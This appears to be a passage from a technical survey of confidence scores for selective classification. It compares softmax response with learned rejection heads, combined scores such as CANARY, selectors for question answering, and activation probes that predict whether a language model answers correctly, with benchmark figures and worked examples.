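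The result was the opposite on CAMELYON, where ConfidNet had an AURC of 5.04, half the 10.1 of softmax response. ConfidNet also kept a small advantage on shifted data. These results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of their usual five. Still, the difference is large enough to rule out the claim that learned heads always rank worse.

Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of the four scores on CAMELYON's ordinary test data, but after the shift its AURC was far worse than softmax response's, 218 against 143. Anyone who chose a score using only the ordinary test data would have picked one that did badly after the shift. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Deep Gamblers was already worse on familiar subclasses and fell much further behind on unseen ones.

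Softmax response also deteriorated sharply under most of these shifts. On BREEDS its AURC rose from 8.19 to 175, and the learned scores ended up close to that. Choosing a different one of these scores would have changed AURC far less than the shift did.

The benchmark contains a rough version of the swap test too. For networks trained with Deep Gamblers, Jaeger and colleagues also ranked inputs by softmax response averaged over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). Compared with ranking by the abstention logit, this lowered AURC from 101 to 54.8 on iWildCam and from 89.8 to 66.3 on CIFAR-100. Dropout can account for only part of the improvement, because applying it to an ordinary network's softmax response lowered AURC by less, from 62.3 to 52.6 on iWildCam and from 70.2 to 67.0 on CIFAR-100. On CAMELYON's ordinary test data, the abstention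 logit did slightly better, with an AURC of 4.08 against 4.30.

Studies of medical images had similar results in the same period. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without a deliberate shift. None of the advanced methods consistently did better than softmax response. A 2023 benchmark by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, found that no score beat softmax response across all the sources of failure in medical imaging.

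### How metrics and data splits change the ranking

Two scores can change places when only the metric changes. Suppose a score ranks n inputs and puts an error in position k. That error raises the selective risk at every coverage from k/n upward, so it adds about ln(n/k)/n to AURC. A newer metric, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. Under AUGRC, the same error adds about (1 − k/n)/n. The table leaves out the common factor 1/n:

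| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC | Weight in selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% from the top | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 90% from the top | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |

An error near the top of the ranking adds as much to AURC as six or seven errors in the middle, whereas selective risk at 80% coverage weights them all equally. A head that gives its highest scores to a few wrong predictions can therefore have a poor AURC but a low selective risk at the coverage where the system will run.

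The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones can also mislead because it doesn't account for how many errors the classifier makes. Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by that kind of measure, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed it. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC reflects both accuracy and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and dropout with softmax response had the lower (better) AURC, at 5.23 versus 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 versus 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

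Pugnana and colleagues trained each method on a single split of the data and then resampled the test set 100 times. Their error bars therefore measure how much a result varies with the choice of test inputs, but not how much it would change with new training data or new starting weights.

The way data is split can also determine whether a test includes any shift. *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) combines X-rays from four public collections. One split divides each collection between training and validation, so both sets come from the same sources. Another keeps whole collections out of training, and only this split tests a rejection rule on X-rays from an unfamiliar source. Both of the paper's rejection rules use the class outputs, so the study doesn't test a learned head.

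To limit such effects, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) fixes the architectures, image augmentation, attack strength and metric definitions before comparing training objectives. Tuning is harder to equalise, because a head has settings that softmax response doesn't need. The very low learning rates in the 44-dataset benchmark show that giving every method the same search budget doesn't ensure that every head is tested fairly.

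### Results from 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 mostly used networks trained from scratch, while many recent classifiers start from a large pretrained model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on both kinds of classifier, including the learned confidence outputs of ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's method, and Deep Gamblers. On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, learned confidence heads were among the leading scores for detecting ordinary mistakes, along with softmax response and GEN, which is also computed from the class probabilities. On a fine-tuned Vision Transformer, softmax response and GEN led. Learned heads can match softmax response on familiar data, at least on the small image collections in this benchmark.

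Different scores performed best on images from outside the training classes. On VGG-13, the scores that most often ranked first used the raw logits when the new images resembled the training data, and measured an input's position relative to class patterns or decision boundaries when the images were less similar. On the Vision Transformer, the best scores often measured how poorly the internal features could be reconstructed from a compressed version. These tests compare images of unknown classes with correctly classified images of known classes, so they don't measure how well a score finds mistakes on, say, blurred photographs of known objects.

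Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the tests on unfamiliar images with another metric, which measures how many of those images a system accepts when it also accepts 95% of the correctly classified familiar ones. The score that had ranked first under AUGRC stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 comparisons. The results for Deep Gamblers networks changed the most.

A learned score can still do much worse than softmax response when the classifier is accurate. *RAT* (2025) includes a model that is 97.55% accurate, so 1,000 validation images contain only about 25 errors to learn from. RelU, an uncertainty estimator trained on half the validation set, had an AURC times 1,000 of 8.54 on this model, compared with 4.43 for softmax response. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax calculation without training a separate estimator, did better than both at 3.48.

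Fitting a combination of scores can also make the ranking worse. In Gogulapati's 2026 experiment with a frozen classifier, softmax response alone had an AURC times 1,000 of 8.60 on 10,000 test images, and a fitted combination of softmax response and entropy had 8.56. Adding a third score, the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training data, raised the combination's value to 13.57. The experiment used one training run, but this increase is much larger than the difference between the first two values.

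Other recent comparisons omit trained heads and cover only ready-made scores. These scores can disagree even when they are computed from the same class probabilities. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). Softmax response ranks the first image higher, but the gap between the two largest probabilities ranks the second higher, by 0.32 to 0.21. A head that loses to softmax response might therefore still beat another ready-made score, and a head that beats softmax response might lose to another one.

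The top-ranked methods are also still often tied. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) tests a new score on 15 synthetic and 17 real datasets. The new score ranked first on average in both groups and was significantly better than entropy, but it was statistically tied with a simpler consistency score. The comparison did not include softmax response.

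*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that, for pretrained models that match images with text, softmax response consistently found mistakes better than three scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Adding a measure of similarity between images improved on softmax response with each of the three image encoders tested.

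## Cases in which a second signal beats the classifier's confidence

Softmax response can stay high even when the network's internal values for an image are unusual for the predicted class. Shin and Kim's CANARY score therefore combines softmax response with a measure of how typical the image is.

### Distance from correctly classified images

CANARY has no trained head. It compares each new image with training images that the classifier got right:

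1. Find the 512 directions along which the internal values of those training images vary most, and discard them. A Vision Transformer with 768 internal values has 256 directions left.
2. Along the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to each correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Keep the 100th smallest distance.
3. Convert this distance to a typicality t, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert softmax response to m, the share of those images with a lower softmax response.
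4. Rank images by **w × ln(m) + (1 − w) × ln(t)**.

Shin and Kim tune the weight w on ordinary validation images and get values between 0.70 and 0.95, so softmax response always gets more weight than the distance.

Suppose w is 0.8 and two images both have m = 0.60. One is typical of its class, with t = 0.70, and scores −0.48. The other is unusual, with t = 0.02, and scores −1.19, which ranks it level with a typical image whose m is 0.25.

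Shin and Kim discard the 512 main directions because these mostly separate the classes, which softmax response already reflects. In one of their experiments, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised the distance score's own AUC by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with softmax response, which shows how much the class information in the two scores can overlap.

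A score that is weak on its own can also be useful when combined with another. On EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, the distance alone had an AUC of 0.758, while softmax response had an AUC above 0.83 on both ordinary and shifted images. This classifier still gained the most from combining the two.

The main tests cover five ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions each. Of these, 75 are artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of familiar objects. The last two columns give AURC times 1,000, after subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking:

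| Classifier | AUC of softmax response on ordinary images | Softmax response under shift | CANARY under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

The gain is largest for classifiers whose softmax response ranks ordinary images worst. It is too small to matter much for the two classifiers at the top of the table. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training showed the same pattern. AUC under shift rose by 0.42 points for the version with the worse softmax ranking and by 0.08 points for the other.

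CANARY did at least as well as softmax response in 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and condition. These are far from 385 independent tests, since 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same validation images. On ImageNet-R, which is more informative, CANARY lowered EfficientNet-B4's excess AURC from 140.4 to 108.9.

CANARY can't catch every confident error. If an image of one class has internal values typical of another, its distance will be small and its wrong prediction will look safe.

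### A penalty for unfamiliar images

An older combined score aims at images that belong to none of the training classes. Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, take the amount by which softmax response falls short of 1 and multiply it by a penalty:

**score = −(1 − softmax response) × (1 + exp(−b × (v − a)))**

The second measurement, v, tends to be low for unfamiliar images. In one version, v is minus the size of the component of the internal values that lies outside their main directions. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average v on familiar data, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation.

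At an average v, the penalty factor is 1.05, so familiar images keep almost the same order as under softmax response. The factor rises to 2 when v is three standard deviations below average and to 8.4 when it is five below. An image with a softmax response of 0.95 and a v five standard deviations below average therefore ranks the same as an image with a softmax response of 0.60 and an average v.

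Xia and Bouganis tested a score that combines softmax response with a second signal, using a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions on familiar images. With softmax response, the system also accepted 43% of images from nine unfamiliar collections, compared with 35% with the combined score. With either score, it accepted 52% of the network's mistakes on familiar images. Plain softmax response was still the best choice when such mistakes made up most of the total penalty for errors.

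The combined score was less reliable in Shin and Kim's later tests, where it fell below softmax response in 96 of the 385 combinations. Those tests use known classes under changed conditions, but the score was designed for a different problem. CANARY may also do better because it measures typicality within the predicted class, while the older score compares an image with the training data as a whole.

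### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

A system can also get a second signal by running the classifier again on slightly altered images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, rotated each image by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added faint noise, blurred it and compressed it. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

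A prediction that flips after a two-degree rotation seems fragile, and the classifier's original output may already show that fragility. The label flips only if changes in the leading logit and a rival logit close the gap between them. Kalita and Singh prove that this requires the logits to move a Euclidean distance of at least the gap divided by √2. If the top two logits are 5 and 3, for instance, they must move at least 1.41.

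The original logits already contain the gap, so the repeated runs can help only if right and wrong predictions *with the same original logits* tend to change differently across runs. This is the theory section's condition for a useful second score, applied to this score.

On unaltered images, the condition failed almost completely. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of only 0.515. Across 16 convolutional classifiers, the consistency score averaged an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax response, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

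The result was different on noisy photographs, where the consistency score beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUC. The classifiers' average confidence on these photographs exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring was the most useful single alteration, with an AUC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

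Consistency also helped against images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. In a mixture of clean and attacked images, it ranked errors with an AUC of 0.87, while softmax response scored 0.32, which is worse than chance. An attacker who also optimised for stable predictions could hide the attack, but these attacks changed the classifier's answer in fewer than 10% of attempts.

Kalita and Singh next trained models to combine consistency with confidence, varying the labelled data those models learned from. The table shows the change in AUC on noisy images:

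| Training data for the combination | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other corruptions, none of them noise | +0.002 |

Consistency was informative about errors on noisy images in every row, but the combination learned to use it only when trained on labelled examples of noise. On blurred images, a combination trained on the other corruption families even lowered AUC by 0.046.

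### A selector for questions from mixed sources

Shifted training examples mattered less in an earlier study of text. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) examines a language model that answers questions by picking a phrase from a passage. The model was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which include questions about news stories and trivia.

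The same softmax response corresponded to different accuracies in the two halves of the test. At 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the others. A score that helps identify a question's source can therefore improve the ranking.

Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether an answer was right. It had seven inputs: the passage length, the answer length and the five largest softmax probabilities. Its 3,200 training examples were all new to the question-answering model. Half came from SQuAD and half from another collection, different from the one in the test. The table shows the share of questions each system could answer with 80% accuracy, averaged over all pairings of the five collections:

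| Acceptance score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax response | 48.2% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% |
| Softmax response averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% |
| Selector trained on both, with dropout information | 60.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Exposure to shifted questions accounts for less than a third of the basic selector's gain. When trained on the same number of examples, all from SQuAD, the selector still answered 5.4 percentage points more questions than softmax response did.

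Averaging softmax response over 30 dropout runs did slightly better than the basic selector and didn't require training a selector. But it took about 30 times as much computation per prediction, whereas the random forest takes very little.

The selector's advantage depended on mixing SQuAD questions with questions from other sources. When Kamath and colleagues used only one kind, the selector and softmax response had almost the same AURC.

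### A selector for questions about photographs

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, found a large gain without any deliberate shift. Their models take a photograph and a question as input and select an answer from a fixed list. Ten people answered each question, and a model gets partial credit for an answer that only a few of them gave.

The selector is a small network that takes as input the frozen answering model's internal representations of the image and question, along with its answer probabilities. Whitehead and colleagues trained the selector to predict how much credit the answer will receive, using 86,000 questions that were not in that model's training set.

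The most accurate model earned 70% of the available credit on 106,000 test questions. At a selective risk of 1%, it could answer about 7,200 questions (6.8% coverage) using softmax response and about 16,600 (15.7%) using the selector. A perfect ranking would have allowed 65.7% coverage. At a selective risk of 20%, the selector raised coverage only from 82.3% to 82.7%. The selector therefore helped mainly by removing errors from the top of the ranking.

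Some of those top-ranked errors came from how softmax response handles synonyms. Suppose a model gives 0.48 to "sofa" and 0.47 to "couch". Its softmax response is only 0.48, even though people may have given both answers, so a correct answer like this can rank below a wrong answer that has no synonym. The selector can learn that some answers are interchangeable. Whitehead and colleagues show a test question where it accepted such an answer and softmax response did not.

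Vector scaling, a simpler correction, achieved much of the same improvement. It gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset, so unlike temperature scaling it can correct errors specific to one class. It raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 12.4% on the most accurate model. On the three other models tested, it achieved between 15% and 75% of the selector's gain.

The answering model can't train on the 86,000 labelled questions that are set aside. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) avoids this loss by splitting the training data into parts and, for each part, training a model on all the others. That model then answers the questions in the part it didn't train on, and the correctness of its answers shows which questions are hard for a model that hasn't seen them. The final answering model trains on all the data, and its selector learns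 from the correctness labels for the earlier models' answers.

A question can therefore count as hard for the selector even if the final model has memorised its answer. This addresses the shortage of training errors that limited ConfidNet, though the errors come from similar models, not the one in use. The paper reports that learning from all the data can improve both accuracy and abstention. The method requires several extra training runs, but only the final model and its selector run afterwards.

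### Repairing softmax response without a head

The success of vector scaling suggests that, more generally, a second score may get credit for correcting a fault in the classifier's confidence that a simple adjustment could have fixed.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested ways to repair the confidence estimates of 84 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL classified images accurately, but its softmax response ranked predictions so badly that selective risk never fell below 5% at any coverage. After the repair, it reached 2% selective risk at 55.3% coverage.

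Their best method subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides the results by their overall size, and uses the largest as the confidence score. To compute the size, it raises each result's absolute value to a power p, adds up these powers and takes the pth root. Only p needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose it well.

An invented example with 1,000 classes and p = 5 shows how the repair changes the order:

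| | Largest logit | Second largest | Other 998 logits | Softmax response | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 8 | 7 | about 0 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Image B | 6 | 2 | about 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Image B's top class has no serious rival, but its softmax response is low because 998 unlikely classes each take a little probability. The repair removes most of their effect, so image B then ranks above image A. Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers they could improve tended to be underconfident. They suspect the cause is training methods that deliberately soften the labels.

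The available repairs noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. Softmax response remains the recommended choice for the other 26. On VGG16, an older network, normalising the logits made the ranking slightly worse. The repairs also helped on shifted data. On a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 with the repair could keep its original accuracy of about 81% while classifying 78.7% of the images, compared with 76.2% under softmax response.

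CANARY's gains may partly reflect the same fault, since it helps most where the softmax ranking is poor. Shin and Kim compared it with 19 other scores, but not with logit normalisation. Comparing CANARY with a repaired softmax response would show how much the distance itself contributes.

### When declined inputs go to another model

A cascade sends the inputs that a small classifier declines to a larger, more expensive model. Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule for declining depends on how much more likely the larger model is to be right, so even a perfect estimate of the small classifier's accuracy on each input isn't enough to decide what to decline.

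Suppose the small model has a 60% chance of being right on one image and a 70% chance on another, while the large model's chances are 62% and 95%. Sending the second image to the large model improves expected accuracy far more than sending the first, even though the small model is more confident about the second. We can't tell this from the small model's confidence unless the large model's accuracy follows a predictable pattern.

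Jitkrittum and colleagues found that trained deferral rules can do much better than confidence in three settings: when the larger model is good at only some kinds of input, when the labels are noisy, and when the data shift. The first setting requires a second model, so a rejection head that helps there may offer no benefit in a system that only declines to answer.

### How the successful selectors differ from failing heads

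The question-answering selectors learned from many errors on examples that the answering model had not memorised. Kamath and colleagues' 3,200 examples contained roughly 1,300 wrong answers, judging by the model's accuracy on each collection. The 86,000 visual questions contained the equivalent of about 26,000 wrong answers for the most accurate visual model. SelectiveNet and the abstention-logit methods have no comparable set of errors to learn from.

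Held-out errors aren't enough, however. REG and SELE also had them but came last on multi-class problems in the 44-dataset benchmark. The training target matters too. When Whitehead and colleagues trained their selector to label answers as right or wrong instead of predicting partial credit, its coverage at 1% risk fell from 12.9% to 6.5% on their validation questions.

The successful scores also kept the classifier's confidence as an input. Without the five softmax probabilities, Kamath and colleagues' selector could answer only 24.6% of questions at 80% accuracy, about half of what softmax response achieved alone. The full selector could answer 56.1%, and removing passage length reduced that to 51.7%. Passage length helped because it differs between collections, but it couldn't replace confidence.

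Keeping softmax response doesn't guarantee success either, since Gogulapati's fitted combination got worse when it included a distance. None of these studies trained a SelectiveNet or an abstention logit on the same held-out data, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the data rather than the design of the head.

Two papers tested whether the extra labelled data would have helped more if used to train the answering model instead of a selector. Whitehead and colleagues added the selector's examples to the answering model's training set and ranked its answers by softmax response. The model became more accurate but could answer fewer questions at low risk than with the selector. Kamath and colleagues had a similar result with examples from a collection that differed from the test data. Retraining the answering model raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.8%, compared with 56.1%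 for the selector. But when the extra examples came from the same collection as the shifted test questions, retraining gave a lower (better) AURC, 16.4% compared with 17.9% for the selector.

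## Probes that predict whether a language model is right

The visual question-answering models in the last section chose from a fixed list of answers, so every answer had a softmax response. A language model that writes freely has no such list. It computes probabilities only for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers use several substitutes for softmax response. The separate score usually comes from a correctness probe, which does the same job as a rejection head in an image classifier.

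### The model's own confidence

The closest substitute is token probability, the average log-probability that Zhang and colleagues compared with TruthRL. It reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. If a model writes "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, each answer has a probability of about 0.5, even though both name the same city.

Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. The system samples ten answers to the same question, and if seven match, its confidence is 0.7. But this takes ten times the computation, and a model that repeats the same mistake still gets a high confidence score.

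The system can also prompt the model to output a number as its confidence score. In a variant called P(True), the prompt is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model can answer correctly, and the system uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

These scores don't all estimate the same thing. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular answer is right from the share of attempts at a question that succeed. Let p be that share and s a score that depends only on the question. Then

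**expected squared error on one attempt = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)**

If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, 0.6 is the best score a probe can give from the question alone, but its expected squared error on a single answer is still 0.24. Only a score that uses the answer can reduce this error. Consistent with this, *HARISSA* (2026) reports that probes predict correctness better from the model's activations after the answer than from those before it. However, a probe used before the answer can save the computation needed to generate a bad one.

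### Fitting a linear probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest methods:

1. Give the model many questions and record its activations in one layer at the last token of each question. For each question, this is a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, do the same for those it got wrong, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, w.
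4. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along w from the midpoint of the two averages.

Suppose there are two activations instead of thousands, and their averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (4, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 1), so its score is (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7. A positive score means the question looks more like those the model gets right.

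This method needs little data. About 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

Logistic regression, the other common method, learns the weights by minimising cross-entropy and converts the weighted sum of activations into a probability. The sum usually includes a constant that adjusts the predictions to how often the model was right on the training questions, so the probabilities can be too high or too low on different questions.

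The idea of training an extra output to predict whether a language model can answer a question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, the output predicted success before the model proposed an answer. It did well on its training tasks and partly generalized to new ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Later studies have examined ranking and calibration more closely, though usually separately.

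### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted probes to six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from a trivia collection called TriviaQA. They tested the probes on new trivia and on five other kinds of question, without refitting. For comparison, they trained a predictor that saw only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. They also asked each language model for its confidence. The table gives the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the six models:

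| Test questions | Probe | Question-text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The question-text predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but its performance dropped much more on other factual questions. It can learn which trivia topics are hard, but that knowledge helps little with sums or birth years. The activations evidently contain some information about the model's chances of being right that carries over to other factual questions.

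On GSM8K the probe was close to chance for every model, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes fitted on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the low scores come from poor transfer to mathematics. The direction that separates known from unknown facts differs from the one that separates solved from unsolved word problems.

Stated confidence was a weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was within 0.002 of chance on four of the six kinds of question, as if the model gave nearly the same number every time. Stated confidence was more useful for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where it beat the probe on sums (0.91 against 0.84) and on GSM8K (0.60 against 0.50). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't test token probability or agreement between samples, so we can't tell whether the probe would beat those.

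Some models also sometimes answered "I don't know". These replies counted as wrong, and the questions that prompted them tended to get the lowest probe scores. Part of the probe's AUC therefore comes from predicting that the model will decline to answer, which is already clear from the answer itself.

### Losing calibration without losing the ranking

AUC measures only ranking, and the difference-of-means score isn't a probability, so those results don't measure calibration. Yang and colleagues did test calibration. They had three newer models attempt each question 100 times, then trained linear probes to predict the share of successful attempts. They scored the probes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share, where lower is better.

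These are their results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. SimpleQA is a collection of very hard factual questions, and MATH-500 contains competition mathematics. The percentages show how often the model succeeds:

| Probe trained on | SimpleQA (4%) | TriviaQA (65%) | GSM8K (96%) | MATH-500 (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
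| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The SimpleQA probe's Brier score of 0.85 on GSM8K is terrible. A random number between 0 and 1 would score about 0.32. If the probe had predicted 3.9%, the success rate on SimpleQA, for every GSM8K problem, its predictions would have been about 92 percentage points too low on average, and it would have scored between 0.84 and 0.88. Its actual score is therefore what we'd expect if it had carried the old success rate over to the new questions. A GSM8K probe tested on SimpleQA makes the opposite mistake and gets almost the same score.

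In this table, similar success rates seem to matter more for transfer than a shared subject. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, yet the SimpleQA probe did worse on TriviaQA than random numbers would. The TriviaQA probe did well on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. The same transfer worked less well with the other two models, with Brier scores of 0.14 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalise reasonably well within a subject, especially in mathematics. But gpt-oss-20b solves 96% of both GSM8K and MATH-500, so some of the apparent generalisation within mathematics may come from similar success rates.

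Lost calibration and lost ranking need different repairs. If a probe still ranks the new questions correctly but its probabilities are all too low, adding a constant to its scores before converting them to probabilities can fix the general level, and this takes only a modest number of labelled examples. A probe that no longer ranks the questions correctly needs retraining. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, the trivia probes had lost their ranking on GSM8K. The SimpleQA probe had clearly lost calibration on GSM8K, but Yang and colleagues don't report its ranking, so it may have lost both.

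Probe scores that are too high or too low overall cause problems if the system uses a fixed threshold or receives several kinds of question together. Suppose a probe gives solvable word problems 0.10 and unsolvable ones 0.05, and gives known trivia 0.60 and unknown trivia 0.30. The ranking is perfect within each kind, but when the two are mixed, any threshold low enough to accept the solvable word problems would also accept all the unknown trivia.

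One remedy is to train the probe on both kinds of question. Yang and colleagues trained a single probe for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Its Brier scores were 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on GSM8K, as good as those of separate probes. Training on both didn't always help on other tasks. For Qwen3-8B, adding trivia to the GSM8K training data worsened the Brier score on MATH-500 from 0.07 to 0.14.

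### Which model is it?

Yang and colleagues also compared their probes with stated confidence and P(True) on the same questions. To make the comparison fairer, they used the training labels to correct both with a curve that can only rise. The probe had the lowest Brier score on all seven question collections for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and on five for Qwen3-8B.

The result was reversed with gpt-oss-20b. Corrected stated confidence beat the probe on six collections and tied on the seventh. Even without the correction, stated confidence ranked questions better than the probe on six of the seven, so its advantage wasn't just calibration. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the success rate, compared with 0.21 for the probe.

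The prompt included an instruction to reason about uncertainty before giving a number, so the model may have worked out part of the answer first. This reasoning can take about as much computation as answering, while the probe takes less than writing one token.

Agreement between samples had the weakness described above, since a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. With 20 samples per question from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, agreement did about as well as the probe on TriviaQA, with a Brier score of 0.105 against 0.110. On SimpleQA, where that model is right only 2% of the time, agreement did much worse than the probe, scoring 0.114 against 0.013.

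These comparisons use overall scores. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report how often the probe and the model's own confidence would accept different questions at the same coverage, which a swap test requires.

### When the model reasons for longer

A probe that reads only the question has to predict the outcome of everything the model does afterwards. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, varied how much of that there was. They ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on mathematics, took the most common of five answers, and trained probes to predict whether it would be right:

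| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUC, linear probe | AUC, nonlinear probe | AUC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's performance fell as the model improved. The nonlinear probe's performance partly recovered at high effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the activations, but in a form that a linear probe can't easily read.

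The evidence for that recovery is weak. Each AUC is an average over three test sets, one of which is a 2025 competition with only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so that set's AUC depends on how the probe ranks the two failures. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the average by 0.17, which is more than the gap between the two probes.

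The decline also appeared in a larger test of 2,975 problems from American school competitions. The rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The nonlinear probe's correlation fell further, from 0.44 to 0.11. The predictor that used only the words in the question also got worse, so the decline may be partly because the remaining failures are harder to predict from the question by any method. For example, the activations before a long calculation starts may contain no sign of a slip the model will make midway through.

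Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes for predicting success with predictions based on the question's length and wording, but not with the model's own confidence. They also didn't test transfer from mathematics to programming, so their AUCs measure the probes only on the kind of problem they were trained on.

### How much the activations add

A probe uses the same activations that produce the model's output probabilities, so it can get a good AUC just by recovering the model's output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. Only the remaining signal could help a probe rank answers better than the model's own confidence does.

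*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, from October 2026, measures that remainder directly. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) starts with a predictor that already uses information from the output and adds the activations. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, it added only 0.002 and 0.004. The probe by itself was stronger on the database task, but the other predictor was already near the maximum there. **A high AUC for a probe alone therefore doesn't show that adding the probe is worthwhile.**

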